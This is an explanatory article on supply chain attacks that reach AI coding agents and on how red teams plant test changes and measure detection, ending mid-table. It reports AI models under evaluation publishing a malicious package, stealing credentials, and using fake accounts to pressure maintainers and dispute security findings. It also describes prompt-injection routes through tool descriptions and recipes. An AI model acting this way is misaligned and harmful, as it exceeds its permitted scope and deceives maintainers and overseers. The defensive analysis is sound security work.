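# Supply chain attacks on AI agents: do code review and integrity checks catch planted code and build-file changes?

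## Where a planted change can enter the software an AI agent uses

A software supply chain attack reaches its target through software that the target's developers got from someone else. The attacker puts harmful code into a library, plugin or build tool, and the victim receives it through a channel they already trust, usually as a routine update. A *planted change* is any code or configuration that someone inserts to do such harm. Security teams also plant harmless stand-ins to test whether their defences detect them.

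An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out; a coding agent does this on software projects. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer, 2026) describes the loop that separates such an agent from a chatbot. The model replies with a command, the surrounding software runs it on the user's machine, and the model uses the output to pick the next command. This lets the agent compile and run code, read the error, try again, and install missing software. On a personal laptop it does all this with the user's own permissions, so both the agent and any planted change it installs and runs there can reach the user's passwords and login keys.

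### From a developer's edit to a running program

Suppose thousands of programs use a small JavaScript library that converts dates between formats. For each of them, the library is a *dependency*, meaning software written by other people that a program or agent needs in order to run. One of the library's developers finds a bug and edits two lines on her own computer. At this point she can write whatever she likes, and so can anyone who has taken over her computer or account, or a coding agent she has assigned to the bug. Almost nothing checks the code at this stage, since her tests only cover whether the dates are converted correctly.

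An attacker submits the edit to the project's repository, the shared store of its source code, as a *pull request*, a set of proposed changes that somebody reviews before the project merges it. Anyone can send one to an open-source project. A maintainer, one of the people with the authority to accept changes, reads the added and deleted lines, sometimes with comments from an AI reviewer. This is the first serious check, but it covers little beyond what the pull request alters. One new line in a list of dependencies may bring in forty thousand lines of somebody else's code that the reviewer isn't shown. Maintainers are often unpaid, and a patient contributor with a few fake accounts can wear one down.

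After the merge, an automated system called a *build pipeline* tests the source code, turns it into a release and publishes it. Files in the repository partly control the pipeline, so a pull request that edits one of those files changes what the pipeline does. The pipeline also downloads tools and dependencies. An attacker who controls any of these, or the build machine, can add code that never appeared in a pull request, as the intruders at the software company SolarWinds did in 2020. Two kinds of evidence can connect a release to its source. A *provenance record* is a signed statement of which source and which build pipeline produced the release. A *reproducible build* gives the same output, bit for bit, whenever anyone builds the same source in the same way, so an outsider can repeat the build and compare the result with the published file.

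The finished release goes to a *registry*, a public store from which people and programs download packages, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. Anyone with publishing rights can upload a new version, and the upload does not have to match the repository. The 2024 backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool, depended on such a mismatch. Attackers therefore try to obtain publishing rights. Expert Insights' *Supply Chain Attackers Are Targeting AI Coding Tools* (2026) summarises a review by the security firm Intel 471 of ten months of attacks up to June 2026, including two in which attackers gained these rights. In March, attackers deceived the lead maintainer of Axios, a JavaScript library for web requests, and used the credentials they obtained to publish by hand. In June, a group of campaigns known as IronWorm abused trusted publishing, in which the registry accepts uploads from a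 named pipeline that presents a short-lived identity token. Registries introduced trusted publishing so that nobody would have to store a long-lived credential that could be stolen, but the IronWorm attackers gained publishing rights without such a credential.

Registries and security companies need time to scan new packages for malware. In April 2026 npm added a minimum release age setting, which keeps the installer from using any version younger than the user specifies. The delay helps only if someone else notices the planted change during that time.

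A coding agent working on an unrelated program now needs the date library. It reads that program's *manifest*, the file that lists a project's dependencies and the commands to run at install or build time. A manifest often accepts a range of versions, so installing from the same manifest on different days can fetch different versions. Vyskočil and colleagues consider it particularly devious when a dependency that was trustworthy in earlier versions turns malicious in a minor upgrade. A *lockfile* defends against this by recording the exact version, and usually the *hash*, of every dependency. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and it changes if the file changes. The installer calculates the hash of each download and stops if it differs from the recorded one. But when a developer or an agent asks for the upgrade, the installer writes the new version's hash into the lockfile,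 so later installs accept that version even if an attacker planted something in it.

Planted code may run during installation, before any program has used the library. An *install script* is a command that a package runs automatically when it is installed, which gives an attacker a simple way to run planted code. GitHub said in June 2026 that version 12 of npm would run such scripts only if the user explicitly opted in. By then some attackers had stopped relying on them. Expert Insights describes two examples. A June campaign moved execution into the files that control compilation, which scanners do not check if they read only the manifest's scripts. In a May compromise of the package node-ipc, the code ran only once an application loaded the package.

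The last check comes when the library runs. A sandbox, which limits what a program can reach, may block or record an attempt to read keys or contact an unknown server. Coding agents tend to run the program's tests, and with them the library, as soon as installation finishes. Some agents ask the user to approve each command first. Vyskočil and colleagues think this works as long as the user pays attention, but they expect, from experience rather than measurement, that most developers will eventually choose "allow all". They also doubt that lists of forbidden commands work, because agents have reportedly got round a ban on git, the standard version-control program, by calling its functions from a Python script. They propose treating the agent as untrusted and running it in a container isolated from the rest of the machine. This limits the damage a planted change can do, but it doesn't ensure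 that anyone will find out the library was malicious.

### What agents add to the path

An agent can choose its own packages. When it hits an error, it may decide that a package will fix it and install that package before any person has seen the name. Attackers have begun to write packages that agents are likely to choose, as in the PromptMink campaign.

Agents also use material that older programs did not. A *skill* is a downloadable folder of instructions, and often scripts, that gives an agent a new ability. A *tool server* is a program that provides tools for an agent to call, usually over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections. Instruction files in a project's folder describe how the agent should work there, such as which tests to run. Settings determine which tool servers the agent connects to and which commands it may run without asking.

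In several of these places, an attacker can plant instructions in plain English instead of code. Prompt injection is text that a model is given to read but follows as an instruction. Tool descriptions are an obvious place for it, because an agent has to read a tool's description to use the tool. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes a malicious tool server that the agent cannot distinguish from a legitimate one and that extracts private data through instructions hidden in its descriptions. A scanner that searches for suspicious code may miss these instructions.

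Attackers already combine conventional malware with prompt injection. According to Expert Insights, a worm called SANDWORM_MODE, which the security company Socket analysed in February 2026, added rogue tool servers to the settings of Claude Desktop, Cursor and Windsurf, three applications through which people work with AI models. It then used prompt injection to make the assistant itself collect login keys, cloud credentials and npm publishing tokens. In June, the company JFrog found hijacked npm packages that used no install script. Instead, they carried a task that an editor starts automatically when a user opens the package's folder and has marked it as trusted. According to Vyskočil and colleagues, the March 2026 attack on LiteLLM, a library for calling language models, tried to steal the key an agent uses to log in to its model provider.

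Chu divides an agent into seven layers, including the tools it runs and the outside ecosystem that supplies them, and claims to prove that a control at one layer has no power to detect an attack confined to another. The claim doesn't cover attacks that affect several layers. A package that rewrites an agent's settings, for example, leaves evidence in both the package and the settings, so a defender has more than one chance to find it. Chu also surveyed 116 papers and found no defence against ecosystem attacks whose effects build up from one session to the next, which is perhaps the more useful result. However, one person classified all the papers, and the search left out vendor advisories and talks at hacker conferences, where much practical defence work appears.

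### Checking what code does and checking where it came from

Code review, malware scanning and trial runs are attempts to work out how code will behave. An *integrity check*, such as one using hashes, signatures or provenance records, tests whether a file is the expected one and came from the expected place. The two kinds of check fail on different attacks, so the way a planted change got in affects which checks are likely to miss it.

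Suppose the developer of the date library is malicious, or a maintainer merges a stranger's harmful pull request. The pipeline builds the release from the official repository, and the provenance record accurately shows this. The integrity checks correctly pass, because every hash matches and the file came from the expected source. Only someone who examines what the code does can catch the harmful change.

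An attacker can also leave the source code clean and replace the release on the build machine, or upload a different file with stolen credentials. Source code review cannot catch this, because the planted change is not in the source code. Comparing the release with its source can expose the change, and so can a missing provenance record if earlier releases had one.

Code review and scanning have to be scored differently from hash comparison. Reviewers and scanners make judgements that are sometimes wrong, so they should be measured by their *detection rate*, the share of planted changes they flag for the right reason, and their *false-alarm rate*, the share of harmless changes they flag as malicious. Both rates are needed, because a scanner that flagged every package would miss no planted changes but would be unusable. A hash comparison is almost never wrong about whether a file matches its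 expected hash, but if the planted change was already in the file when that hash was recorded, the file will pass. The share of attacks that an integrity check catches therefore depends mostly on which attacks the testers included.

### Who plants changes

Criminals plant changes for money. In the cases above, they mostly wanted credentials, which give access to other systems and sometimes include publishing rights for other packages. State groups plant changes to spy; the United States government attributed the SolarWinds intrusion to Russian intelligence. Testers plant harmless stand-ins for malicious code, with the system owner's permission.

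In 2026, AI agents under evaluation also began planting changes, though no one had asked them to attack outside software. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) describes a test in which its model Claude Mythos 5 had to break into a machine on a practice network and retrieve hidden information. The prompt stated that everything was a simulation with no internet access, but the internet was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that supplied the environment. The model published a malicious package on the real PyPI. The package stayed there for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it.

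One of the 15 was a security company's scanner, which routinely installs Python packages to check them for malware. The planted code ran on the scanner and stole credentials, which the model used to get further into the company's infrastructure. So a check that has to run a package is itself a place where a planted change can do harm. A hash comparison would not have helped any of the 15, since each received the exact file the publisher had uploaded. PyPI's security systems removed the package automatically.

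Anthropic found this incident, and two others that did not involve packages, by reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs. The model had its usual safety training but ran without the filters and monitoring that Anthropic adds for public use, which Anthropic says would have blocked the behaviour. Early in the run, the model reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet were real, but then wrongly concluded that it was not. Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment, meaning its disposition to act as its developers intend. This is the company's assessment of its own mistake, and at the time of publication it was still discussing an independent review with the evaluation organisation METR.

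The same model, Mythos 5, did something similar that July in tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI (2026) reports that the model submitted malicious code to a software maintainer who had no part in the tests, and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm followed. The tests covered seven models and 122 runs, on simulated networks that AISI had isolated from its other systems.

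AISI then tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for this behaviour before the model's public release, as *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes. A tool called Petri used language models to simulate the whole scenario, so no action touched a real system, and the testers switched off the filters that normally block such activity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. Some of its methods targeted code review, such as posting comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security findings. Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. When AISI rewrote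 the instructions so that only the listed local systems were in scope, complete attacks still occurred, but only occasionally.

These percentages measure how often a model completed an attack in a simulated world. Language models also generated that world's responses, so the percentages don't show how often a real maintainer would accept the code or a real registry would leave it in place. Help Net Security reports that AISI's main reservation is simulation awareness. The model may have noticed signs that its surroundings were artificial and behaved differently because of them. AISI still thinks it is possible, based on the transcripts and the earlier incidents, that the model would attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

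## How teams plant harmless test changes and measure what is caught

Nobody can measure a check's detection rate from real attacks, because nobody knows how many planted changes the check missed. Testers who plant the changes themselves know how many there were and where each one went in, so they can count the misses. Companies usually do this in a *red team* exercise, in which some of the security staff or a hired firm play the attacker, and the blue team, the people who normally watch for intrusions, try to notice and respond.

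GitLab, whose software stores code and runs build pipelines, publishes most of its red team's rules, so outsiders can see how such an exercise works.

### Choosing a threat and getting permission

A team starts by choosing a particular attack to imitate. GitLab's *How the Red Team Operates* describes how the team chooses threats with the company's threat intelligence staff, who track real attackers' activity. The choice also determines where the test begins. If the team wants to know what a hijacked library could do once it is inside, it can start from an *assumed breach*, in which a trusted insider deliberately lets the attacker in and leaves the traces of a real intrusion. This saves a lot of time, but the exercise can't measure the checks that the insider bypassed, so a team that wants to know whether reviewers notice a harmful pull request has to submit one.

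GitLab's *Red Team Rules of Engagement* allows stealth operations, which only a few people know about. A leader in security incident response, the senior manager responsible for the red team, and everyone the team plans to brief must approve each one. The rules allow malicious code commits, interference with build pipelines, and dependency confusion, in which an installer fetches a public package because it has the same name as a private one. Testing systems that belong to other companies often requires the owners' permission, and an employee's work laptop is in scope only if that employee has opted in. The red team may not touch home networks or approach staff through personal email and social media. If the team suspects it has disturbed a live service, it must suspend the activity and tell the people who were briefed.

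Those people are the "trusted participants", a small group who share a private chat channel with the red team. Anyone else who notices something odd and asks whether the red team caused it gets a standard reply that neither confirms nor denies it. GitLab wants staff to treat every suspicious event as real, and an honest answer would end the test. A manager who needs to know can file a disclosure request.

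When someone asks through official channels whether activity belongs to the red team, the team pauses any stealth activity until it can give a definite answer. If the activity is its own, the team follows a plan agreed beforehand. It may continue in secret, stop completely, give up only the systems the defenders have found, or reveal the operation inside the company and continue openly. The last option lets the team measure the remaining controls, which an exercise that ended at the first alarm would not test.

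### Building and releasing the test change

Suppose a company wants to know whether it would notice a hijacked version of the date library. The testers make a private copy and add an install script that does nothing except send a unique number to a server they control. If the number arrives, they know the script ran, and they can match the number to an entry in their log.

A scanner that looks for stolen credentials would not be expected to flag a change this mild, a script that sends a number, so a miss would be little evidence of how well the scanner works. Testers therefore also have to imitate the suspicious part of an attack, using fake materials. Splunk's *Defending Against npm Supply Chain Attacks* presents a free kit that does this for Shai-Hulud, a worm that infected more than 500 npm packages in September 2025. The kit creates a disposable project and installs demonstration packages,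 whose install scripts notify a mock server on the same machine that they have run. Another test writes made-up credentials to a file and commits it to a disposable repository. Defenders can then look for the file changes, new processes and network requests that the real worm would cause, without exposing any real secrets. A reset script cleans up between runs.

Testers sometimes plant code that could cause harm. In 2022 the German testing firm Code White put packages on the public npm registry while working for its clients. JFrog objects in *Testing resiliency against malicious package attacks* that the packages gave the testers remote control of any machine that ran them, which was far more access than the test required. Someone else could hijack such a payload and seriously harm the company being tested.

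The team should introduce the change at one point in the supply chain and record which checks come after it. A change that starts as a pull request has to pass review, the build and the installer's checks. One that starts in a company's internal package store has already skipped review, so an alarm there doesn't show whether reviewers would have caught the change. The team also has to confirm that the test environment is closed. A mistake about this let Anthropic's model publish to the real PyPI.

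### Recording what reacts, then removing and repairing

GitLab's red team logs each action it takes, with the time and network address. Someone then has to match these entries with the defenders' alerts, a step GitLab has automated for part of its monitoring. Baltman's *Build an automated detection testing framework with GitLab CI/CD and Duo* (April 2026) describes the system, called WATCH. GitLab built it because detection rules can break without anyone noticing, for instance when a log changes format. Replaying old log entries would not reveal every such fault, because it skips log collection.

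Each week WATCH schedules its tests at random times. Before a test runs, WATCH registers the alerts that the test should trigger. The test then does something suspicious, such as resetting an administrator's password, in a staging environment, which is a copy of the service that customers don't use. WATCH checks each incoming alert against the registered test by comparing the time, the account or address behind the activity, and the rule that fired. A later job notifies the team if an expected alert did not arrive. A dashboard shows how long each alert took. Every test must include its own cleanup step.

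Matching on the rule lets WATCH count only catches made for the right reason. If a test imitates credential theft and the only alert concerns an unusual login time, the credential rule has still failed. But WATCH keeps matched alerts from incident responders to spare them false emergencies, so it measures the alarm system, not whether a person would act on the alarm. Baltman gives no overall pass rate, and the examples in his article are suspicious uses of accounts and projects rather than planted packages.

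GitLab also runs open exercises, called purple teaming. In the short version, which takes one or two weeks, the red and blue teams run an attack technique together, usually in a virtual machine. The blue team checks whether it detected anything, and the two teams then write or improve the detection rule. They can later rerun the technique as a regression test. These exercises are better for improving detection than for measuring vigilance, because the defenders know an attack is coming and where to look.

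Once the exercise ends, the team has to remove what it planted. Deleting the package may not be enough, because lockfiles and download caches can still contain the test version. The team should also replace any real credential that the test exposed. Fixing the weaknesses found in the exercise takes longer. GitLab turns each recommendation into a tracked task, records whether the responsible group adopted it fully, partly or not at all, and calls the resulting figure its adoption rate. A high adoption rate means that people accepted the advice, but only another test can show that the fixes work. Baltman says WATCH can replay techniques from earlier red team operations for this purpose.

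### What past exercises found

The best-documented older exercise dates from 2021, when a large provider of online software asked Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, to attack its development environment. Quist explains in *Anatomy of a Cloud Supply Pipeline Attack* that the researchers modeled their attack on the SolarWinds intrusion and posed as malicious insiders. According to Palo Alto Networks' *Unit 42 Cloud Threat Report, 2H 2021* (2021), they had only limited access to the company's build system but could download every code repository. The 154 repositories identified nearly 80,000 cloud resources and contained 26 pairs of access keys that developers had written directly into the files. Most of the keys no longer worked, but some did and led to administrator rights over the company's cloud.

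This took one researcher three days, according to Palo Alto Networks' *Highlights From the Unit 42 Cloud Threat Report, 2H 2021*, at a customer with what most people would consider mature cloud security. The customer's defenders noticed some of the activity through alerts from the only account they monitored, out of more than 50 cloud accounts that the researchers identified. Palo Alto Networks sells one of the two monitoring products involved, so it had a commercial reason to stress this finding, but the number of unmonitored accounts hardly depends on which product is better.

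The exercise gives evidence about whether an intruder is noticed on the way to the build pipeline, but not about whether a later check would have stopped a changed release. Palo Alto Networks' *New Cloud Threat Research on Software Supply Chain Attacks* (2021) says only that the keys would have let the researchers control the development process and carry out an attack. None of the company's accounts of the exercise describes them altering a release.

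Praetorian, another security firm, put a planted change through the pipeline of a client, a financial technology company. *Red Team Supply Chain Attacks in Modern Software Development Environments* describes the exercise. Two of the client's employees acted as a "white team" and answered the attackers' questions about its unusual in-house systems. The attackers spent a week writing their tools, including a Java dependency with a backdoor. One of the client's engineers placed it among the legitimate dependencies, and the ordinary build picked it up. From there the attackers reached the pipeline's secrets and finally took over a live application with "little to no detection". Because an insider placed the file, the exercise did not test whether an outsider could have done so. It is also a poor model for a team that wants an inert change, because it used a working backdoor in a live environment.

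A second Praetorian client's email and web defences held up against phishing, and its monitoring software was able to contain malware that an employee deliberately ran on a MacBook. The attackers then moved to the build and production systems, where faults in the build server gave them privileged access to several production databases. Those systems lacked the monitoring software used on the laptops, and the client's response was ineffective. A company can therefore detect most attacks on its laptops and almost none in its build pipeline, and an average detection rate would hide the difference.

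GitLab's *Stealth operations* (2023) describes an operation in which the defenders did better. A briefed volunteer from outside the security department downloaded an altered version of a popular open-source desktop tool, which gave the red team access to the laptop. The team stole browser cookies, used them to hijack the volunteer's sessions, and moved on towards further targets. An alert fired, and the incident responders, most of whom did not know it was an exercise, traced the attack back to the download. No check had stopped the altered tool from running, and the account attributes the alert to what the attackers did afterwards.

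In another exercise, a dependency planted by a major financial institution's red team spread through the institution. Phylum's *Encrypted npm Packages Found Targeting Major Financial Institution* reconstructs the exercise with the institution's help. The red team took over a developer's workstation and changed a widely used internal library so that it depended on a package the team had put on public npm. Development groups updated the library as usual, and the planted code ran on many machines. Phylum, an outside company that scanned public registries, flagged the packages in early November 2023. It was trying to warn the institution when the institution's director of offensive security contacted it on November 20. Phylum describes no internal check that stopped the spread.

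Test attacks on AI agents can also be hard to get working, as the payments company Block found when it attacked employees through its own agent, goose. Block's *How We Red-Teamed Our Own AI Agent* reports that the testers first hid instructions in calendar invitations and sent about 50 a day. After about five days, nobody's agent had followed them. Employees used many different models, and after an update the calendar tool often failed to fetch the invitation. The testers then switched to a poisoned "recipe", a shareable bundle of instructions and settings for goose. Several people loaded it, but a typo in the hidden instructions stopped the attack. On the third attempt, the testers reported a fake bug to goose's developers, and one of them ran the recipe. It installed a program that imitated credential-stealing malware, and Block's detection team soon noticed and isolated the affected environment.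 Goose now displays a recipe's instructions when a user loads it and strips out the invisible characters that had hidden the attack.

The failure caused by the typing error doesn't count as a catch by Block's defences. A test change that fails because the testers made a mistake, or because the model happened to ignore it, counts as neither caught nor missed. Because the same model may follow an instruction on one run and ignore it on the next, testers need repeated runs with each model to measure how often a planted instruction works.

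### What the numbers can support

Besides the detection and false-alarm rates, testers should record the time to detection and the stage at which somebody stopped the change. The stage matters because an alert only two minutes after a credential is stolen is still too late to prevent the theft. It also distinguishes a change that a reviewer rejected from one that somebody found on 500 laptops. If an exercise ends before anyone notices the change, the testers should record "not detected in 30 days", or however long the exercise lasted. Leaving such cases out of the average detection time would make the defenders look faster than they are.

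Small samples are the commonest problem with the detection rate. Suppose a scanner catches ten planted changes out of ten. It could still have a fairly high true miss rate and have been lucky. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of catching all ten is (1 − m)^10. Setting this equal to 5% and solving gives

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

If the scanner catches ten out of ten test changes, that only rules out miss rates above about 26%, at the usual 95% confidence. To lower that limit to 5%, it would have to catch 59 out of 59. If it catches nine out of ten, the true miss rate could be as high as 39%. A single success, such as GitLab's, only rules out miss rates above 95%. One exercise can prove that a gap exists, which is often all its owners want, but it can't prove that there are none.

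The formula also assumes that the test changes are independent and resemble the attacks that matter. If a team plants the same trick 59 times under different package names, that is closer to one test than to 59.

False alarms become a problem because planted changes are rare. If a scanner with an 80% detection rate and a 2% false-alarm rate checks 10,000 changes, one of them planted, it flags on average 0.8 planted changes and about 200 harmless ones. Only about one alarm in 250 is real. If each alarm takes ten minutes to investigate, checking them all takes more than 33 hours, for an 80% chance of finding the planted change. To make half the alarms real, the scanner would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.008%, or one harmless change in 12,500.

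Test collections often hide this. When the same scanner runs on a collection in which half the changes are planted, almost 98% of its alarms are real. Its detection and false-alarm rates are the same, but planted changes make up more of the mix. The false-alarm rate is therefore the test figure to apply to daily work, and testers can measure it only if they include plenty of ordinary, harmless changes, including some that look suspicious. Splunk warns that its own scanner can flag a package that legitimately compiles code during installation.

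The third calculation is how many planted changes get past two checks used together. Suppose a reviewer and a scanner each miss 30% of planted changes. If their errors are independent, both miss 9% of the changes (0.3 × 0.3). But they may tend to miss the same changes, and if they miss exactly the same ones, the pair still misses 30%. Two scanners that both read only the manifest's install scripts would come close to this. The pair can also miss fewer than 9% if each check tends to catch what the other misses, as code review and a comparison of the release with its source might.

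Testers can't work out the overlap between the two checks from their separate rates. They have to run both checks on the same planted changes and count how many get past both. If the exercise stops at the first alarm, they lose this information. In daily use, the later check receives only the changes that the earlier one let through. These may be harder to catch, so a rate measured on unfiltered changes can overstate how well the later check performs.

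### How a test can mislead

People look harder when they expect a test. GitLab's refusal to say whether an event is an exercise and WATCH's random timing reduce this effect but don't remove it, because staff know that the red team exists. GitLab also tries not to set off incidents on weekends and holidays, out of consideration for the people on call. Response times from these exercises therefore mostly describe working days, although a real attacker can choose a holiday.

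Test changes may also be easier to catch than real ones. Praetorian points out that attackers do not face a red team's limits on time and money. A test can also be too easy if it and the detection rule come from the same past attack. For example, Splunk's kit creates a file with the name that Shai-Hulud used, and one of Splunk's detection rules searches for that name. An alert confirms that the logs arrive and the rule works, but it is little evidence that the rule would catch the next worm, which may use other names. Test changes can also be harder to catch than real ones, because a red team that can consult a white team starts with knowledge that most criminals would need weeks to acquire.

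Tests on public registries reach people who never agreed to take part. The clearest example is Code White's packages, which were the work of an intern. JFrog's *Npm Supply Chain Attack Targets Germany-based Companies with Dangerous Backdoor Malware* shows that JFrog at first took them for a real attack on leading industrial firms, and The Record's *How a pentester's attempt to be 'as realistic as possible'* reports that ReversingLabs and Snyk also published warnings. A month later, the security firm Mend flagged npm packages that imitated a software company's internal ones, then learned from the company that they were part of its own security testing. The company told Mend that its systems had not been susceptible.

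These episodes were accidental blind tests of the outside scanners, which caught the packages. They don't give a detection rate, because outsiders don't hear about test packages that every scanner missed, so nearly all the public cases are catches.

JFrog also complained that Code White's packages carried no notice that they were part of a test. A notice would have saved the other firms some work, but it would also have revealed the test to every reviewer. For most purposes, a company can avoid this conflict by using a private registry, because it owns the registry and can consent to the test.

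Unpaid maintainers must consent to a test themselves, because no company can consent for them. Researchers at the University of Minnesota sent deliberately flawed patches to the Linux kernel's maintainers without their agreement, and the experiment became the standard example of an ethical failure in this field. Testers can instead copy a project into a private repository and recruit reviewers who agree to take part but don't know which changes are planted, or whether any are. These reviewers will probably be more alert than maintainers working through their usual long queue, so their detection rate is best treated as an optimistic estimate.

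## What human reviewers catch

A reviewer who opens a pull request usually sees the changed lines with a few unchanged ones around them, the author's description, and the results of the project's automated tests. An attacker who submits a change also writes its description, and can make the change sound harmless. The tests cover only what somebody thought to check, and whoever writes a new feature often writes its tests too. The reviewer therefore has to rely mostly on reading the changed lines.

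Whether a line is harmful often depends on code that the reviewer isn't looking at. In *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software*, Wu and Lu describe a case from the Linux kernel, which runs on billions of devices. A contributor saw that a function failed to clean up after an error and added a line to do so. This looked like ordinary good practice, but the kernel already did the same cleanup elsewhere, so after an error it could release one piece of memory twice. A reviewer could have found the flaw only by reading well beyond the patch. It was apparently an honest mistake, and it stayed in the kernel for five years.

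Some changes also have no readable lines to judge, like the binary test files that held part of the XZ Utils backdoor.

### The "hypocrite commits" experiment

In August 2020, Wu and Lu of the University of Minnesota tested whether a stranger could get a security flaw into the Linux kernel by hiding it in a small, helpful-looking fix. They called such a fix a "hypocrite commit", a commit being a change recorded in a project's history. Kernel developers propose changes by emailing patches to a public list, where maintainers review them much as they would a pull request. Each of the researchers' patches was meant to fix a real but minor fault while creating a use-after-free, a bug in which a program keeps using memory it has already freed. Attackers can sometimes exploit such bugs to take over a machine.

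The paper describes how the researchers sent three patches, each changing fewer than five lines, from a Gmail account that hid their identities. They planned to keep the flaws out of the kernel by revealing each one as soon as a maintainer replied that the patch looked good, before it was merged. They would then ask the maintainer not to apply the patch and supply a correct one. Wu and Lu reported that the maintainers agreed not to go ahead in all three cases, and that no flawed patch became a commit. They concluded that a malicious contributor could realistically introduce use-after-free bugs into Linux.

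The paper also contains some low catch rates, which are easy to mistake for the result of this experiment. Wu and Lu collected use-after-free bugs from January 2015 to August 2020. They counted the bugs that maintainers had blocked in review (N_C) and those that had got into the kernel and come to light later (N_E), then calculated

catch rate = N_C / (N_C + N_E)

The estimated catch rate was 56.6% for the baseline group and only 19.4% for the kind of bug that was hardest to spot. These rates describe past patches, where the bugs were presumably mostly honest mistakes, and not the three patches in the experiment. Wu and Lu call the rates upper bounds because some bugs that got through are still undiscovered. But their search may also have missed bugs that maintainers blocked, for example when a reviewer asked for a correction without naming the problem, which would make the estimates too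 low.

### What happened to each patch

The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports kernel development, has a Technical Advisory Board of kernel developers. In spring 2021 the board traced what had happened to the patches and found five under two invented names, one of which was James Bond. Lu (2021) quotes the board's full report in *Re: Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident*, beneath the university's response.

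| Sent (2020, UTC) | First reply | Was the patch flawed? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 4 | None for weeks | An incomplete attempt at a genuine fix; the researchers say it was not part of the experiment | The maintainer ignored it, because developers had learned that the name was false |
| August 9 | 7 hours | Yes | Maintainers rejected it as a copy of an earlier bad patch |
| August 21 | 7 days | No | The maintainer merged it |
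| August 21 | 5 hours | Yes | A reviewer rejected it and suggested corrections |
| August 21 | 6 days | Yes | The maintainer rejected it and suggested corrections |

Reviewers rejected all three flawed patches and merged one correct patch. Its senders had meant it to be flawed but misunderstood how the kernel handles a certain class of hardware. The board could not see why the paper still presented this patch as an incorrect change. Kernel developers later asked for the patch to be removed anyway, because the project does not accept contributions under false names.

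The university's response says that all four patches in the experiment "were stopped before making it past the review stage", although it also notes that one was valid. But the board's report identifies the valid patch as a commit in the kernel repository, so that one was not stopped. The researchers had described it as harmful, and it was still in the kernel the following April. Their safeguard was therefore weaker than they claimed, since the patch did no damage only because they were wrong about it.

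No flawed patch got past review, so the experiment does not support the paper's main claim. The board concluded that the review process had "worked as intended", which is true of these patches but is weak evidence of the next attacker's chances. Catching three out of three is compatible with a true miss rate as high as 63%, and one of the three copied a patch so well known for being wrong that it had inspired a conference talk.

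The clean-up that followed gives a better idea of how often patch review misses mistakes, though it wasn't designed as a test. More than 80 developers helped the board re-examine 435 commits, nearly all by members of the same research group. They judged 349 correct. Another 39 were wrong and still needed fixing, 25 had been wrong until other developers repaired them, and one was removed at its author's request. The rest were obsolete or predated the group. About 15% of the commits therefore contained a mistake when maintainers accepted them. Most of the commits came from research projects on finding bugs, so the figure may not hold for other contributors, but it suggests that reviewers were rather lucky to catch all three planted flaws.

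Reviewers also did not recognise an attack in most of these cases. They saw poor code from an apparent beginner, and one reviewer spent time teaching the sender how to correct it. One maintainer ignored the August 4 patch from "James Bond" because the name was known to be false, but another gave a later patch under the same name an ordinary review. A project can reject a planted change for its technical faults without stopping the sender from trying again.

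### The ban and the dispute over consent

The experiment drew complaints in November 2020, when a leading security conference accepted the paper, but the ban came five months later, over other patches. On April 6, 2021, after seven months of silence, the Minnesota group sent the kernel developers a handful of poor patches. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable kernel releases, suspected the group was experimenting on maintainers again. On April 20 he asked the community to stop accepting patches from the university, and then began re-examining its earlier work. The researchers withdrew their paper on April 26.

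The university insists that the April patches were sent in good faith. Machek (2021), a kernel developer replying to the advisory board on the same mailing list, accepted this but objected that an April 29 message still described commits from the university as submitted in "bad faith". He asked whether the kernel developers also owed an apology. In a follow-up, he quoted Kees Cook of the board, who conceded that the phrasing was "sub-optimal" because it did not clearly separate malicious changes from valid fixes.

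Consent was the more serious issue. Wu and Lu argued that they were studying a process, not individuals, and their university's ethics board agreed that this was not research on human subjects. The advisory board's timeline tentatively dates that decision to December 2020, four months after the patches went out. In the comments on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), a reader who said he was among the first to complain to the conference wrote that wasting people's time is a harm, and that research which deceives its subjects needs close independent oversight. Another reader compared the patches to the fake phishing emails that employers send to test their staff, but a third pointed out that somebody senior at the company authorises those emails. Employees have also usually accepted terms that allow for such tests, whereas nobody in charge of the kernel had authorised the patches.

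The researchers eventually apologised in an open letter, quoted in Slashdot's *University of Minnesota Researchers Send Apology to Linux Kernel Mailing List*, for making the community a subject of research and wasting its effort "without its knowledge or permission". According to Tom's Hardware's *The Linux Foundation Has a Few Demands for Banned University*, the foundation asked the university to ensure that future ethics reviews normally require consent. The advisory board recommended that an experienced developer check the university's patches before it submits them, and promised to write guidance for researchers who want to work with the kernel.

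### Do reviewers find more when they look for security problems?

Other researchers have asked volunteers to review code with known flaws. For *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), an early study of this kind, Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues asked developers to find vulnerable code in a web application. They warned that manual review could be expensive and impractical because finding a vulnerability takes several reviewers.

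Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, tested whether it helps to tell reviewers what to look for. They wrote a 160-line Java change that let users register for a web service, and put two flaws in it. After a database error, the code wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an old hash method that attackers can break. In a trial run of the task, two security engineers found both flaws.

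The 150 participants, most of them working software engineers, reviewed this change online. One group received no special instructions. A second was told that the researchers were interested in security problems. The other two groups were told the same thing and also got a security checklist, which had 22 general items for one group and seven items that all applied to this change for the other.

| Instructions | Participants | Found the password in the log | Found the weak hash |
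|---|---|---|---|
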